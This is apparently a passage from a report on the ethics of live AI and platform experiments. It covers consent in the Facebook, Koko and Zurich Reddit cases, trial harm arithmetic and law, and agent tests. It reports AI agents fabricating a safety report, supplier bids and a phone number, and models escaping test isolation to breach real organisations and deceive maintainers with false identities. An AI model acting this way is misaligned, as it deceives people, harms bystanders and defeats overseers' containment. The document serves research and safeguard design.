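Replaying a conversation shows what the new model writes next, but the user never reads that reply. If a lonely person's conversation ends with a message about having nobody to talk to, a researcher can count how often the new model suggests calling a friend, but only the live service could show whether the person calls. Williams and colleagues briefly tried simulating further turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but they were forecasting failure rates in replies, so the result doesn't apply to effects on people that build up over weeks.

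The new model also joins a conversation that the old one helped to shape. Suppose a user has spent 50 messages developing a delusion with the old model's encouragement. A better model might have discouraged it at the third message, and a worse one might have reached the same point in ten messages. Testing both models from message 50 can't reveal that difference. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to the replay environment, so it is only a guess that this limitation explains why the forecast for emotional reliance was too low.

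A new model can change what people use the product for. The warmer persona in the Agnes AI experiment led to more social sessions, so a replay based on the terse persona's conversations would have contained too few of them. People also give longer and riskier tasks to a model they find more capable. Using recent prefixes reduces the error from gradual changes in use, but they can't include requests for a feature added later.

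Very rare disasters are the hardest to forecast. OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at the scale of its experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and the automated search would still have to detect that single example.

Researchers could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and weight the results to correct for this. If they sampled dangerous-looking prefixes at 100 times their normal frequency, they would count each failure in that group as one-hundredth of a failure. They could then find rare failures with fewer replays, provided they knew which prefixes looked dangerous. Oversampling wouldn't help if the danger came from a new ability that the model hadn't used in any recorded conversation, which is one reason Williams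 and colleagues want companies to keep running tests designed to provoke disasters.

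## Consent and harm to users in live experiments

A live test can harm its users in a way that a replay can't. Researchers normally ask participants for informed consent, which means telling them what will happen and the risks, and letting them refuse or leave. Much of the argument over live experiments concerns three cases in which critics said users never gave that consent.

| | Facebook (published 2014) | Koko (announced 2023) | University of Zurich (revealed 2025) |
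| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changed | Which friends' posts people saw | Who drafted messages of support | AI accounts joined debates as if they were people |
| Who knew | Facebook and the researchers | Helpers who used the AI; recipients saw a short label | The researchers, and an ethics committee that saw the plan |
| Who reviewed it | Facebook internally; a university board decided the study was outside its remit | No outside review reported | A university committee with no power to enforce its advice |
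| What followed | Apologies and an expression of concern from the journal | Public criticism and a dispute about what users understood | A formal warning, banned accounts and no publication |

### Facebook's filtered news feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether emotions spread between people without face-to-face contact. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. On each viewing, a post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Everyone could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages.

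When Facebook hid positive posts, people's own updates contained about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per 1,000. Hiding negative posts had a similar-sized opposite effect. These tiny changes don't show that the experiment was harmless. The researchers counted words and didn't ask anyone how they felt, and an average over hundreds of thousands of people could hide a larger effect on a few who were already depressed. The only eligibility rule the paper gives is that people had to use Facebook in English.

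*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014) treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of PNAS, which published the paper, wrote that the data collection may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. He also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human-subjects research.

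Two of the three researchers were at Cornell University, whose review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. According to Retraction Watch, the paper's editor, Susan Fiske, said the researchers had told her that Cornell approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset". But the paper credits all three researchers with designing the study. If the Cornell researchers helped to design it before Facebook collected the data, they did more than analyse an existing dataset, and the board's decision is hard to defend.

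Facebook and the lead author both apologised. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) write in *Unexpected expectations* that the apologies showed the reaction had surprised the researchers, the company and the journal.

### Koko's AI-drafted messages

Koko is a free service where people describe a problem and other users reply with support. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had provided mental health support to about 4,000 people, using OpenAI's GPT-3 to help with about 30,000 messages. Morris told Gizmodo that helpers could ask GPT-3 for a draft and then edit, send or reject it.

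Morris reported that recipients rated AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times halved. Faster replies benefit someone in distress. The ratings are weaker evidence of benefit, because helpers could discard bad drafts and nothing in Morris's description suggests that Koko chose at random which messages the AI would help write. The ratings also don't show whether anyone felt better the next day.

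Accounts differ on whether Koko's users knew that a machine had helped to write the messages. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, described Koko as not having told people first. Morris told Gizmodo Australia that Koko explained the bot when users joined and that each message carried a label. *ChatGPT used by mental health technology application in an AI experiment* (2023) gives the label as "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" and adds that recipients got no explanation of what Koko Bot was. Morris had also said that the benefit disappeared once people learned of the machine's role, which suggests that some of them hadn't understood the label.

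*Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that he later argued that users had known and consented, and that neither knowledge nor consent was necessary because they had accepted the standard user agreement. A label is better than nothing, but a person asking for help in a crisis is badly placed to work out what an unfamiliar name means, and the label arrived with the message, when it was too late to refuse the message.

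### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a mark called a delta to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to join these debates without telling anyone.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous summary, describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third condition used a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas. The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another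 model chose the best, and an account published it after a delay that made it look human.

The personalised comments won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for other people's comments. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving a sample of 478.

The AI accounts lied, which weakens the comparison with people. According to CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), a statement by the forum's moderators, one account posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A made-up experience can make an argument more convincing, so the result doesn't separate skill in arguing from the advantage of inventing evidence. The profiling, which intruded most on people's privacy, made no detectable difference to the success rate.

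The researchers say in their summary that the university's ethics committee approved the study. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the team changed its plan from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. The profiling instructions given to the model, which 404 Media also quotes, falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

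In a message quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the team told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The team also said a researcher had checked every comment for harm, but that check evidently allowed the false trauma stories.

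The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and at first said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After Reddit threatened legal action, the team decided not to publish. It also apologised, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025) reports that the ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

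In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst described how she would have reviewed the study. She would waive consent only if the risk was no greater than in daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge was worth it. The researchers would then have to tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. She thought the study was probably not low-risk because the AI posed as a trauma therapist, though she admitted that she might not have foreseen this.

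The researchers could have used a less deceptive design by asking forum members to volunteer for a month in which some replies might come from an AI, without saying which. Blizzard did this when AlphaStar played StarCraft II. Volunteers would probably have been more suspicious than usual, which would have lowered the AI's success rate, and the moderators say they would have refused the study as it was. But volunteers would have chosen to take part knowing they might be misled about which replies came from an AI.

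### Is accepting the terms of service consent?

People accept terms of service when they open an account, often years before anyone designs an experiment. The terms don't describe the experiment or its risks, and users can refuse only by giving up the service. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies relying on these terms for consent as one of the two main objections to the Facebook study, along with the lack of meaningful outside review. Commenters on Retraction Watch's report also pointed to doubts about whether the terms in force in January 2012 covered research.

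This objection seems right. Accepting the terms may give a company legal permission to vary its product, but it doesn't give users the information they need to decide whether to take part in a particular test. However, the objection doesn't settle whether every test needs informed consent.

According to Relias Media's *Special Report*, the ethicist Michelle Meyer answered Facebook's critics in July 2014. She thinks some tests don't need users' consent. She and her colleagues point out that companies change their products all the time without asking anyone. If Facebook shows everyone a feed ranked in a new way, everyone bears whatever risk the new ranking carries, and nobody learns what it did. If Facebook gives the new ranking to half its users and compares the results, fewer people bear the risk and the company can find out whether the ranking harms them. It would be odd to demand consent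 for the test but not for the change made to everyone's feed.

The argument works when a company has a genuine reason to consider both versions and doesn't know which is better. A test of a new crisis filter against the current product would usually qualify. Koko's experiment partly fits, since helpers were trying a feature the service might have kept. Facebook's experiment is harder to judge. The company already filtered posts, but it's not clear that it would ever have chosen a feed with the happy posts removed.

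The argument doesn't justify the Zurich study, because no one was planning to have fake trauma survivors debate every r/ChangeMyView user. Without the experiment, those users would have faced no such risk from the university. A safety researcher who deliberately gives users a flattering or manipulative model to study its effects on them is in the same position and needs their consent.

### Why people object to A/B tests

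*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* summarises Meyer's finding of an "A/B illusion", her term for the tendency to accept an untested policy but object to a test of it. She and her colleagues published 16 studies of it in 2019, with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions when they insert a tube into a vein. The director could print the precautions on every doctor's badge or hang them on a poster in every treatment room. Participants generally found either policy acceptable, but many objected when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other for a year and planned to adopt whichever saved more lives.

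Lack of consent and unequal treatment can't fully explain the difference. The patients didn't consent to the badge or the poster either, and people still objected to the experiment in scenarios where every policy treated people unequally and at random. Meyer and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that people expect experts to know already what works, and an experiment reveals that they don't.

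In *Critical Condition* (2020), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found instead that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked the worst version in it. If so, a company can avoid most objections by testing only versions that users would accept outside an experiment. The two groups used different scenarios and questions, but both asked people to judge experiments they had only read about. Neither set of studies captures the grievance of someone who discovers that a supposed rape survivor was a program.

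### The cost of finding out

The trial worked out earlier, with 470,000 turns per arm, compares a version that fails in 10 of every 100,000 turns with one that fails in 5. Users in the worse arm would be exposed to about 47 harmful turns, about 24 more than if they had been in the better arm.

The trial causes those 24 harmful turns only if the worse version is the new one. Releasing that version to everyone for the same 940,000 turns would have added 47. If the worse version is the current product, its users would have received the same replies without a trial, and users in the other arm avoid about 24 harmful turns.

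The benefit comes after the trial, when the company adopts the better version. On a service with 10 million turns a day, this prevents 500 harmful turns daily, which offsets the trial's 24 in a little over an hour. A service with 10,000 turns a day would need 47 days to offset them, after a 94-day trial. These figures hold only if the trial detects the difference and the company acts on it, and a trial with 80% power misses the difference one time in five. The calculation also offsets harm to one person against safety for another, which is easier to accept for 24 annoying replies than for 24 that encourage self-harm.

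The figure of 24 is surprisingly constant. For a rare failure with rate p, detecting a halving takes about 47/p turns per arm, and the arms differ by p/2 failures per turn:

extra harmful turns = (47 / p) × (p / 2) ≈ 24

Rarer failures need longer trials, but the expected number of extra harmful turns stays the same. That number rises when the difference between the arms is smaller. Detecting a fall from 10 to 8 failures per 100,000 turns would take about 3.5 million turns per arm and expose users to about 71 extra harmful turns. The number also rises when failures cluster in the same users. With the modest clustering assumed earlier, the 24 extra harmful turns become about 46, and a few people receive several of them.

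### Reducing the harm, and what that costs

A researcher can reduce exposure by giving the new version to fewer people. If one user in ten gets it, the new arm needs only about 331,000 turns, because the much larger control arm gives a precise estimate of the current failure rate. A new version that is twice as harmful then adds about 17 harmful turns instead of 24. The trial needs 3.3 million turns in total, so it takes longer, but it is otherwise a small burden for a large service. A hard limit of 100,000 turns per arm holds the expected number of extra harmful turns to 5 but leaves only about a 25% chance of detecting the difference.

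The researcher could instead limit how long each person uses the new version. This spreads the risk, but it makes the trial useless for studying dependence, which may take weeks to develop.

Excluding minors and people in crisis protects those most likely to be hurt, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of harmful turns if the researcher extends the trial to keep the same statistical power. Suppose half of all failures happen to the excluded group, which sends very few of the messages. The failure rates among everyone else fall to 5 and 2.5 per 100,000, so the trial must run twice as long. It still produces about 24 extra harmful turns, though they affect people better able to cope with them.

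Excluding people also means that the result doesn't apply to them, even though they will probably get the new version after its release. Benchmarks, replays and closely supervised studies with consent can provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers should use information collected before the trial to decide whom to exclude, and apply the same rule in both arms. If someone has a crisis during the trial, the company should switch them to the safer version at once but keep them in the analysis, since the version under test may have contributed to the crisis.

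A stopping rule sets in advance what evidence will end a trial. For example, a team might read flagged replies daily and stop if at least 16 of the first 20 harmful turns come from the new version. If both versions are equally harmful and have the same number of users, the rule stops the trial by chance about 0.6% of the time. If the new version is five times as harmful, the rule stops the trial about 77% of the time, long before its planned end. If it is only twice as harmful, the rule stops the trial about 15% of the time. Counting each user only once prevents a single bad conversation from triggering the rule.

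Early stopping tends to exaggerate the difference, because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has made the difference look large. This is acceptable when the purpose is to protect people, but the team shouldn't report the measured difference as the true one. A stopping rule also can't be triggered by harm that appears after the trial, such as a bad decision a user makes on the chatbot's advice.

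Debriefing means telling people afterwards what happened and why, and letting them withdraw their data. If a study gave people false information, researchers should also tell them exactly what was false. Withdrawals can bias the results if people who had a bad experience withdraw more often, so researchers should report how many withdrew from each arm. They should also finish measuring lasting effects before they correct anyone's beliefs. The correction can't reach everyone. On Reddit, the moderators could list 13 of the AI accounts and leave their comments visible, but Reddit had already removed others, and people who had read the comments and left the forum might never learn that AI wrote them.

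The simplest protection is to recruit people who agree to experiments in general, as POPROX does with its subscribers. They can still be unaware of the details of a particular test. The drawback is that they may be more curious, or less troubled, than ordinary customers.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the main rules on research with human participants are known as the Common Rule. They cover research that a federal agency conducts or funds, if the agency has adopted them, and many universities apply them more widely. The rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) explains that a company's internal product tests, such as Google's experiments on 41 shades of blue, usually fall outside that definition. It adds that this creates an odd incentive,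 because Facebook would have avoided the controversy over publishing its findings if it had used them only to manipulate users' feeds.

The Common Rule generally does not cover research that a company funds itself, even if the company publishes it. Other laws may still apply. Maryland, for instance, extends the federal protections to all research on people in the state, and tests of medical products have their own rules.

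Where the Common Rule does apply, a review board can waive consent. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2014) quotes conditions from the version then in force: the research had to involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver couldn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the study had to be impracticable without the waiver, and participants had to receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The current version keeps these conditions and adds that researchers who need identifiable private data must show that the study couldn't practicably use anonymous data. Expecting people to refuse consent isn't enough to make a study impracticable. A low-risk test of two message layouts could meet these conditions, but a test of whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent would have trouble meeting the minimal-risk condition.

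The European Union's AI Act applies to companies as well as universities. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before an AI system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Articles 57 to 59 provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. The authority must agree on safeguards with the company before any real-world test in a sandbox, and Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data for projects in the public interest.

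Article 60 sets conditions for testing high-risk systems outside a sandbox. It covers the systems listed in the Act's third annex, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A company must submit a plan to the national authority and obtain its approval, which in some countries the company can assume if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. The company must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

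Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires informed consent before people take part in a real-world test of an AI system. Testers must tell participants the test's purpose, conditions and duration, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Law enforcement has a limited exception where asking for consent would make the test impossible.

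Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The delay doesn't by itself remove Article 61's consent requirement. The European Commission had also proposed extending Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so a company planning such a test should check the final wording.

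Most experiments that interest safety researchers fall outside Articles 60 and 61. A general chatbot or companion app isn't normally on the high-risk list, and an A/B test of a product already on sale isn't a test before marketing. The Act's ban on seriously harmful manipulation still applies, as do data protection law and the duty to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. But a company comparing a warm persona with a cool one on its European customers usually won't need the specific, documented consent that Article 61 requires for a trial of recruitment software.

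## Live tests that affect people outside the experiment

A user's consent to a live test covers only that user. In a chatbot test, users are most of the people at risk, because the chatbot's replies go to the user who asked for them. An AI agent can also buy goods, post in public, send emails or run code, and these actions reach other people. For example, if a user agrees to try an agent that books appointments, the receptionist who answers its messages has not agreed to take part.

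Researchers can't get consent in advance from everyone a live test might affect, because the agent chooses whom to contact while it works. For example, the AI Village project gives several agents their own computers and open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. Kapoor and colleagues report that its agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

Simulated tools, like those OpenAI used to replay coding sessions, prevent the agent from affecting people outside the experiment. But they also leave out how real people would have responded, which can change the result considerably.

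### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a benchmark in which an agent runs a vending machine. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500, charged it $2 a day, and left it to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Andon Labs and Anthropic then gave a similar job to Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month of trading by this agent, nicknamed Claudius.

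| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | A formula that calculates sales from prices, weather, the day of the week and other factors | Anthropic employees, who could message the agent |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o, writing replies based on facts about real wholesalers | Andon Labs, although the agent didn't know this |
| Restocking | A second AI agent | People from Andon Labs |
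| Result | Net worth, averaged over five runs | The shop's net worth over time, and an account of what went wrong |

The best model on the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. It tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived, decided that the business had failed, and wrote to the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a crime. Another model wrongly accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action unless he repaid it within one second. Most of the failed runs began with a similar mistake about a delivery. No real supplier or FBI officer received the messages.

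Customers in the benchmark can only buy an item or not, but the office shop's customers could also talk to Claudius, which led to different problems. Anthropic's employees asked for discounts, and Claudius kept granting them. It gave away some items and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

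Other failures may have had little to do with customers. Claudius once promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and tried to email Anthropic's security team when employees questioned this. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but it resembles the collapses in the benchmark, so running a model for weeks may have contributed more than exposing it to people.

A later instalment, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses became rare, but customers could still talk the agent into bad decisions. It was ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 American law forbids. It also offered an employee a job as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, and it announced, on one person's word, that the staff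 had elected a colleague as the shop's chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful.

Anthropic's staff aren't typical customers, since many of them enjoyed trying to fool the agent. After they began to tire of it, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters run the same test in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent there started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering items such as a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

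By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and others close to the industry, with more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a case that could have affected people who had never used the shop. Someone asked an agent for the machine's latest safety inspection report. None existed, so the agent invented one saying the wiring met specifications and there were no fire hazards.

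Andon Labs required a person to approve important actions, which protected outsiders several times. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget prompted the agent to write to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its research, but a reviewer stopped the email. After someone posed as an Andon Labs employee, an agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each, and the approval step kept it from ordering them. In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. The shop was therefore a live test of how the agent treated its customers, but its dealings with everyone else were largely simulated.

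Andon Labs used what it learned from the real machines to improve the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the agent's final bank balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 and sometimes fabricated bids from suppliers while doing so. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

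The agents in the offices lost money by being too generous, while a newer model in the simulation made money and deceived others as it did so. The two results come from different models, so they don't show that simulation makes agents dishonest. TechRepublic cautions that the simulated result doesn't prove Opus 5 would act this way in a real business. A live test could help settle that, but the agent might cheat real suppliers who aren't part of the experiment.

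### An app in Apple's review queue

*AutoVend* (2026) points out that researchers can learn little from an agent's final bank balance about why it succeeded or failed. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study a few long, messy real-world tasks by closely examining what the agent did. They call these tests open-world evaluations and set up a project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), to run them regularly.

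In the first test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in its programming than in whether it could handle the paperwork. The agent took about 45 minutes to make a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple accepted the app ten days later.

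People had to step in five times. Four of these were unavoidable, for example because Apple requires a person to approve certain steps or the software running the agent crashed. The agent caused the fifth by losing track of the login details the team had given it.

According to its logs, the agent also made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, instead of asking the team for a real one. The number was reserved for fiction, so Apple's calls wouldn't have reached a stranger, but they wouldn't have reached the developer either. The researchers had told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent the number.

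Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its screenshots had obvious formatting errors, so approval is weak evidence of quality. A single success also can't show how often an agent would succeed.

From this test and a survey of similar ones, the team drew six recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the team did in its own test |
| --- | --- |
| State what ability the test measures and what a success would show | Tested whether an agent could get an app published, not how well it could program |
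| Record every human intervention | Reported all five, with the reasons |
| Analyse the logs and publish them | Released the full logs |
| Monitor the agent while it works, for example with a second AI | Checked progress daily, but found the invented phone number only later |
| Do dry runs first | Did two, stopping before submission so as not to burden Apple's reviewers |
| Report the cost | Spent about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and most of the rest on checking for Apple's decision |

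Most of these recommendations are meant to make results more trustworthy. Monitoring and dry runs can also protect bystanders, but the list doesn't include asking or warning the people an agent will deal with. The team did tell Apple's product security staff about its results four weeks before making them public, because spammers could use similar agents to submit apps in large numbers.

This seems a reasonable way to treat Apple. Its reviewers check apps from strangers every day, so one more added little work, and the company got an early warning in return. It would be much harder to justify what happened to bystanders in several security tests that summer.

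### Security tests that reached strangers

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that this led Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

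Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read only a random 1,000 runs, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding an affected one. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic said that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion (State of AI, *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*), so they might never have found out without the review.

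These were benchmark-style tests in which each model did a capture-the-flag exercise, practising breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of data. The tests had no users, and PBS reports that the test environments should have been sealed off from the internet. A benchmark is therefore not automatically safe for people outside it. A test in which the model can only write answers can't directly harm them, but when the model can run code, their safety depends on the isolation working.

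All three models involved also wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A model that makes this mistake may treat a real company as a practice target. The mistake may be common, given how often models in *EvalDetectBench* mistook real coding sessions for tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

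In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. The agent also tried to trick other people into running harmful code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

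Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These results don't establish that Mythos 5 does this 21% of the time, because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits, although agents broke those limits in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

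### What testers owe to bystanders

AISI argues that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits. Testers therefore need to verify that an environment is isolated, even when another company runs it. Anthropic's incidents involved the environment of an outside partner, Irregular, and Anthropic found them by reading old transcripts. Testers could instead check before each run whether the agent's computer can reach anything outside the environment, and refuse to start if it can. AISI will now require a justification for giving agents internet access, and is adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

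Live monitoring can limit the damage when isolation fails or a test needs the internet. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, but its security team didn't notice until the 28th, when a general alarm flagged unusual data transfers. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It is now building monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions as they happen. Andon Labs uses AI systems to monitor its shop agents, but these monitors process only a short stretch of messages at a time and often can't tell whether an agent is being truthful.

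Monitoring that only raises an alarm may come too late, because nobody can take back an email that a stranger has read. Testers should therefore also limit what an agent can do. Andon Labs plans to have a person approve high-stakes actions until it trusts its models and controls more. Human approval is slow, but testers can require it only for actions that affect outsiders. They should also state the limits in the agent's instructions. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because such an instruction hadn't seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

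A sensible limit is to let an agent do to strangers only what a person in the same job could properly do without their consent. An agent running a shop could ask a wholesaler for a price, but not invent a rival's bid to get a better one. The number of enquiries would also need a cap, since sending hundreds would be spam. Tests of whether an agent will deceive or attack people need either a simulation or participants who have agreed to be the targets.

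Bystanders also need someone to contact. In AISI's case, a member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and examined it safely, but the agent was using false identities, so outsiders had no obvious way to trace it to a government test. After the incident, AISI contacted the affected parties and worked with GitHub, where much of the activity took place, to notify users and remove what the agents had left behind. Testers could require agents to give the name and address of the responsible organisation in every message and on every account. People may act differently when they know they are dealing with a test, but for most tasks that is an acceptable drawback.

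Testers should tell affected people as soon as they know enough to be useful. Anthropic had identified all three of its incidents by 24 July, according to Mexico Business News, and told the affected organisations on 27 July, three days before it told the public. This delay was short compared with the months the earliest incident had gone unnoticed, but a company with an intruder in its systems would want to know the same day. Public disclosure also matters because it prompts other testers to check their own records. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its records, and Anthropic has asked other laboratories to do the same. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

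## Who grants researchers access and who can check their results

Outsiders know that Claude models broke into three organisations during tests because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. Researchers who want to study a live service similarly depend on its operator. The operator chooses which researchers to admit, which questions they may ask and what data they see. It can also change the product during a study without telling them.

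Few other fields have this problem to the same degree. Researchers who distrust a food company's claims can buy the food and test it. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, point out that nobody can do this with a platform's internal data, so researchers have to work with the company or leave the subject alone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that the companies are also a major source of research funding, and that regulation based on the research would affect them.

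### The 2020 election studies

The best-documented case comes from social media. In 2020, researchers at Meta approached two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, about studying how its services Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics.

The terms gave the academics a lot of control. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta couldn't block any findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

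Meta's staff handled the data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch analyses run on a shared screen, but they couldn't load the raw data onto their own computers.

The main experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned consenting users to keep the usual algorithmically ranked feed or get a chronological one, with the newest posts first. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with the usual one. On Facebook, they saw 43% less uncivil content but 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6% of the usual feed. Their political attitudes, including how much they disliked the other party, didn't change significantly.

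A second experiment reduced how much content people saw from sources that shared their politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut it from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2% for half of 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects. The team registered its analysis plan before it had the data, and participants could withdraw their data until February 2023. Under a stopping rule, the team would have ended the experiment early if participants' welfare had changed much more than expected.

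These are good safeguards, but one limited what the study could show. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, and they acknowledge that increasing it might have polarised people more than reducing it depolarised them.

### "Independence by permission"

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and published his assessment in *Science* as "Independence by permission". Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about it in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner considered the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but he didn't think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement.

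His main objection was that, even before the academics had any results to protect, Meta influenced what they could study. Some wanted to invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation. Meta refused and allowed only simpler changes, such as a chronological feed or a period without Facebook.

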